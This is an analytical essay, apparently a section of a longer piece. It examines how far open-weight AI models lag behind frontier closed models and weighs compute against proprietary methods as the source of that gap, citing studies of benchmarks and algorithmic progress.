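| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 days |

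R1 caused a shock in early 2025 because few people in the United States had expected a Chinese company to match OpenAI's new reasoning models so soon, let alone give the model away. By Raschka's measure, R1's lag was longer than that of either Kimi model. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds that the gap was smallest around the time of R1. The sources therefore disagree about whether followers have been catching up since then.

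The choice of benchmark explains much of this kind of disagreement. In Raschka's data, Llama 3.1 405B caught up with the best closed model, GPT-4o, 71 days after GPT-4o's release. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, averaged four other benchmarks and found that no open-weight model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek's V3 in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o came out.

Public benchmarks also tend to make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. A developer can train on questions that resemble a well-known test, or accidentally on the test itself, and distillation may transfer a model's performance on familiar questions better than its ability to handle new ones. In the forum analysis, open-weight models were about four to six months behind on nine public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on eight private ones, whose questions developers could not see.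 Likewise, thezvi thought K3 was at least four months behind, and probably six, although its benchmark scores looked close to the best.

Counting unreleased models widens the gap. If Anthropic had a model as good as Fable 5.1 two months before releasing it, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag on 3 December would be about five months instead of three. Followers have unreleased models too, but a company trying to win customers by giving away its weights has less reason to hold back its best model.

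The same lag in days can also mean a larger gap in ability when progress speeds up. When METR's time horizons doubled about every seven months, a model 93 days behind the leader would have had a horizon about 26% shorter. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, its horizon would be about 45% shorter.

The gap also varies by subject. In October, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in cybersecurity, about twice Raschka's figure for general ability. In future, some of that gap may be deliberate. The Next Web reported that Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Models that are months behind can still be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before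 users had received the fixes.

The leaders still can't keep a given level of ability to themselves for long. Even with a ten-month lag, a capability that one company has today would be available for anyone to download before the end of next year. However, the lag doesn't show that a follower could have reached that level first. The three-month figure also comes from a single company, and the best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same date.

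### Secret methods or more compute

To separate the effects of methods and compute, researchers compare what different developers get out of the same amount of training. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted this equation to scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge:

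log-odds of a correct answer = constant + compute effect + period effect + company effect + remainder

The period effect measures improvements that spread across the field, and the company effect measures what one developer does consistently better than others. The remainder is specific to individual models.

Ten times the compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, enough to take a model from 50% correct to about 69%. Over the period, methods shared across the field made training 7.5 times as efficient, equivalent to having 7.5 times the compute. The advantage specific to a company was sometimes much larger. Microsoft got as much from a given amount of compute as a typical small developer would from 60 times as much, while for DeepSeek the factor was only 2.3.

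Even so, compute explained 80–90% of performance at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues report that training compute grew almost 5,000-fold from the best model in the early part of the data, Llama 2 70B, to the best in the last part, GPT-4.5. That figure looks too high, because Llama 2 70B took about 8 × 10²³ operations, and a 5,000-fold increase would put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷, eight times the largest known training run. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's training compute. If it was lower, methods would explain more of the performance gain, though compute would probably still explain most of it.

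Methods mattered much more to developers trying to match a level that someone else had already reached. Among major developers, the compute needed for a fixed, fairly low score on the test fell 50-fold in about two years, and company-specific and shared methods contributed about equally to that drop. The company-specific category includes good training data and the use of stronger models as teachers, so these methods are not always secret. A company that distils a competitor's model would look unusually efficient in these data.

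The history of individual methods also suggests that secrecy used to matter less than compute. An earlier study estimated that better methods made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of this gain by training small models with and without particular improvements. Most of the changes they tested raised efficiency by less than a factor of two, and all of them together, including the transformer, raised it by a factor of 7.9.

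The explanation they propose is that the most important methods help more as models grow. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one word at a time. At a modest level of performance the transformer needed about an eighth as much compute, and at a higher level about a twenty-ninth. Extended to the budgets of 2023, the trend gives a factor of 352. The new rule for balancing parameters and data that DeepMind published with Chinchilla adds a factor of 3.7, and smaller improvements add 2.6:

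352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of this gain. Researchers at Google and DeepMind published both, so the largest gains of that decade were available to everyone, but developers with little compute gained much less from them. At around 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain could be as small as 20-fold.

These results depend on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and a small error in the estimate of how fast the LSTM improves with size would change the factor of 352 considerably. The original 22,000 is also 6.5 times as large as the 3,400, a gap that better data or less well-known tricks might explain.

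*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows what this pattern would mean in an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of a developer's methods and T is its training compute. A company with methods of quality 100 but only 10 units of compute has a capability of 10 × 10 = 100. Better methods would add nothing, while doubling its compute would take it to 20 × 20 = 400. If AI worked like this, a small group that obtained Anthropic's secrets could not use most of them, but OpenAI could use them at once.

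Another possible explanation in the same paper is that researchers found methods that suit large models because they expected models to keep growing. In that case, they might have found equally good methods for small models if they had looked, which would be more encouraging for small groups. Stanford HAI gives OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model, as an example of what careful work on data can do. It has almost 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4 and gets comparable results on several benchmarks. However, on a 2025 mathematics competition, OLMo 3 scored 78%, while the other models in Stanford HAI's comparison scored more than 91%.

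Neither historical study covers the methods that matter most now. Gundlach and colleagues cover only the period up to 2023 and leave out reinforcement learning. Mertens and colleagues calculate compute from parameters and pretraining text alone, so gains from reinforcement learning would appear in their results as company or model effects. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's recent acceleration. Secret methods have therefore probably become more important since 2025, at least at that company, although compute still sets a company's starting level.

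Shared progress alone can't easily explain why followers are so close behind the leaders. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls threefold each year, a developer with a fifth of the leader's training compute would need almost 18 months to match the leader's performance. If it takes only three months, the follower must also be distilling stronger models, have good methods of its own, do better on benchmarks than in practice, or use more compute for its final training run than its total stock of chips would suggest, and all four are plausible for Kimi.

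*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how developers with small budgets catch up with the leading companies. The model assumes that everyone benefits from better methods, and the paper acknowledges that these developers could catch up much more slowly if the leaders shared less. They would still catch up in the long run, provided that some progress continued to spread. But that could take too long to matter if the leaders' methods were improving quickly and their research agents were finding many of the improvements.

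Compute and secret methods also increasingly reinforce each other. A company with more chips can run more experiments and research agents, so it finds more methods that others don't have, and those methods make its chips more productive. A competitor could learn one of them from a paper or a former employee, but it would need similar compute to keep finding new ones at the same rate.
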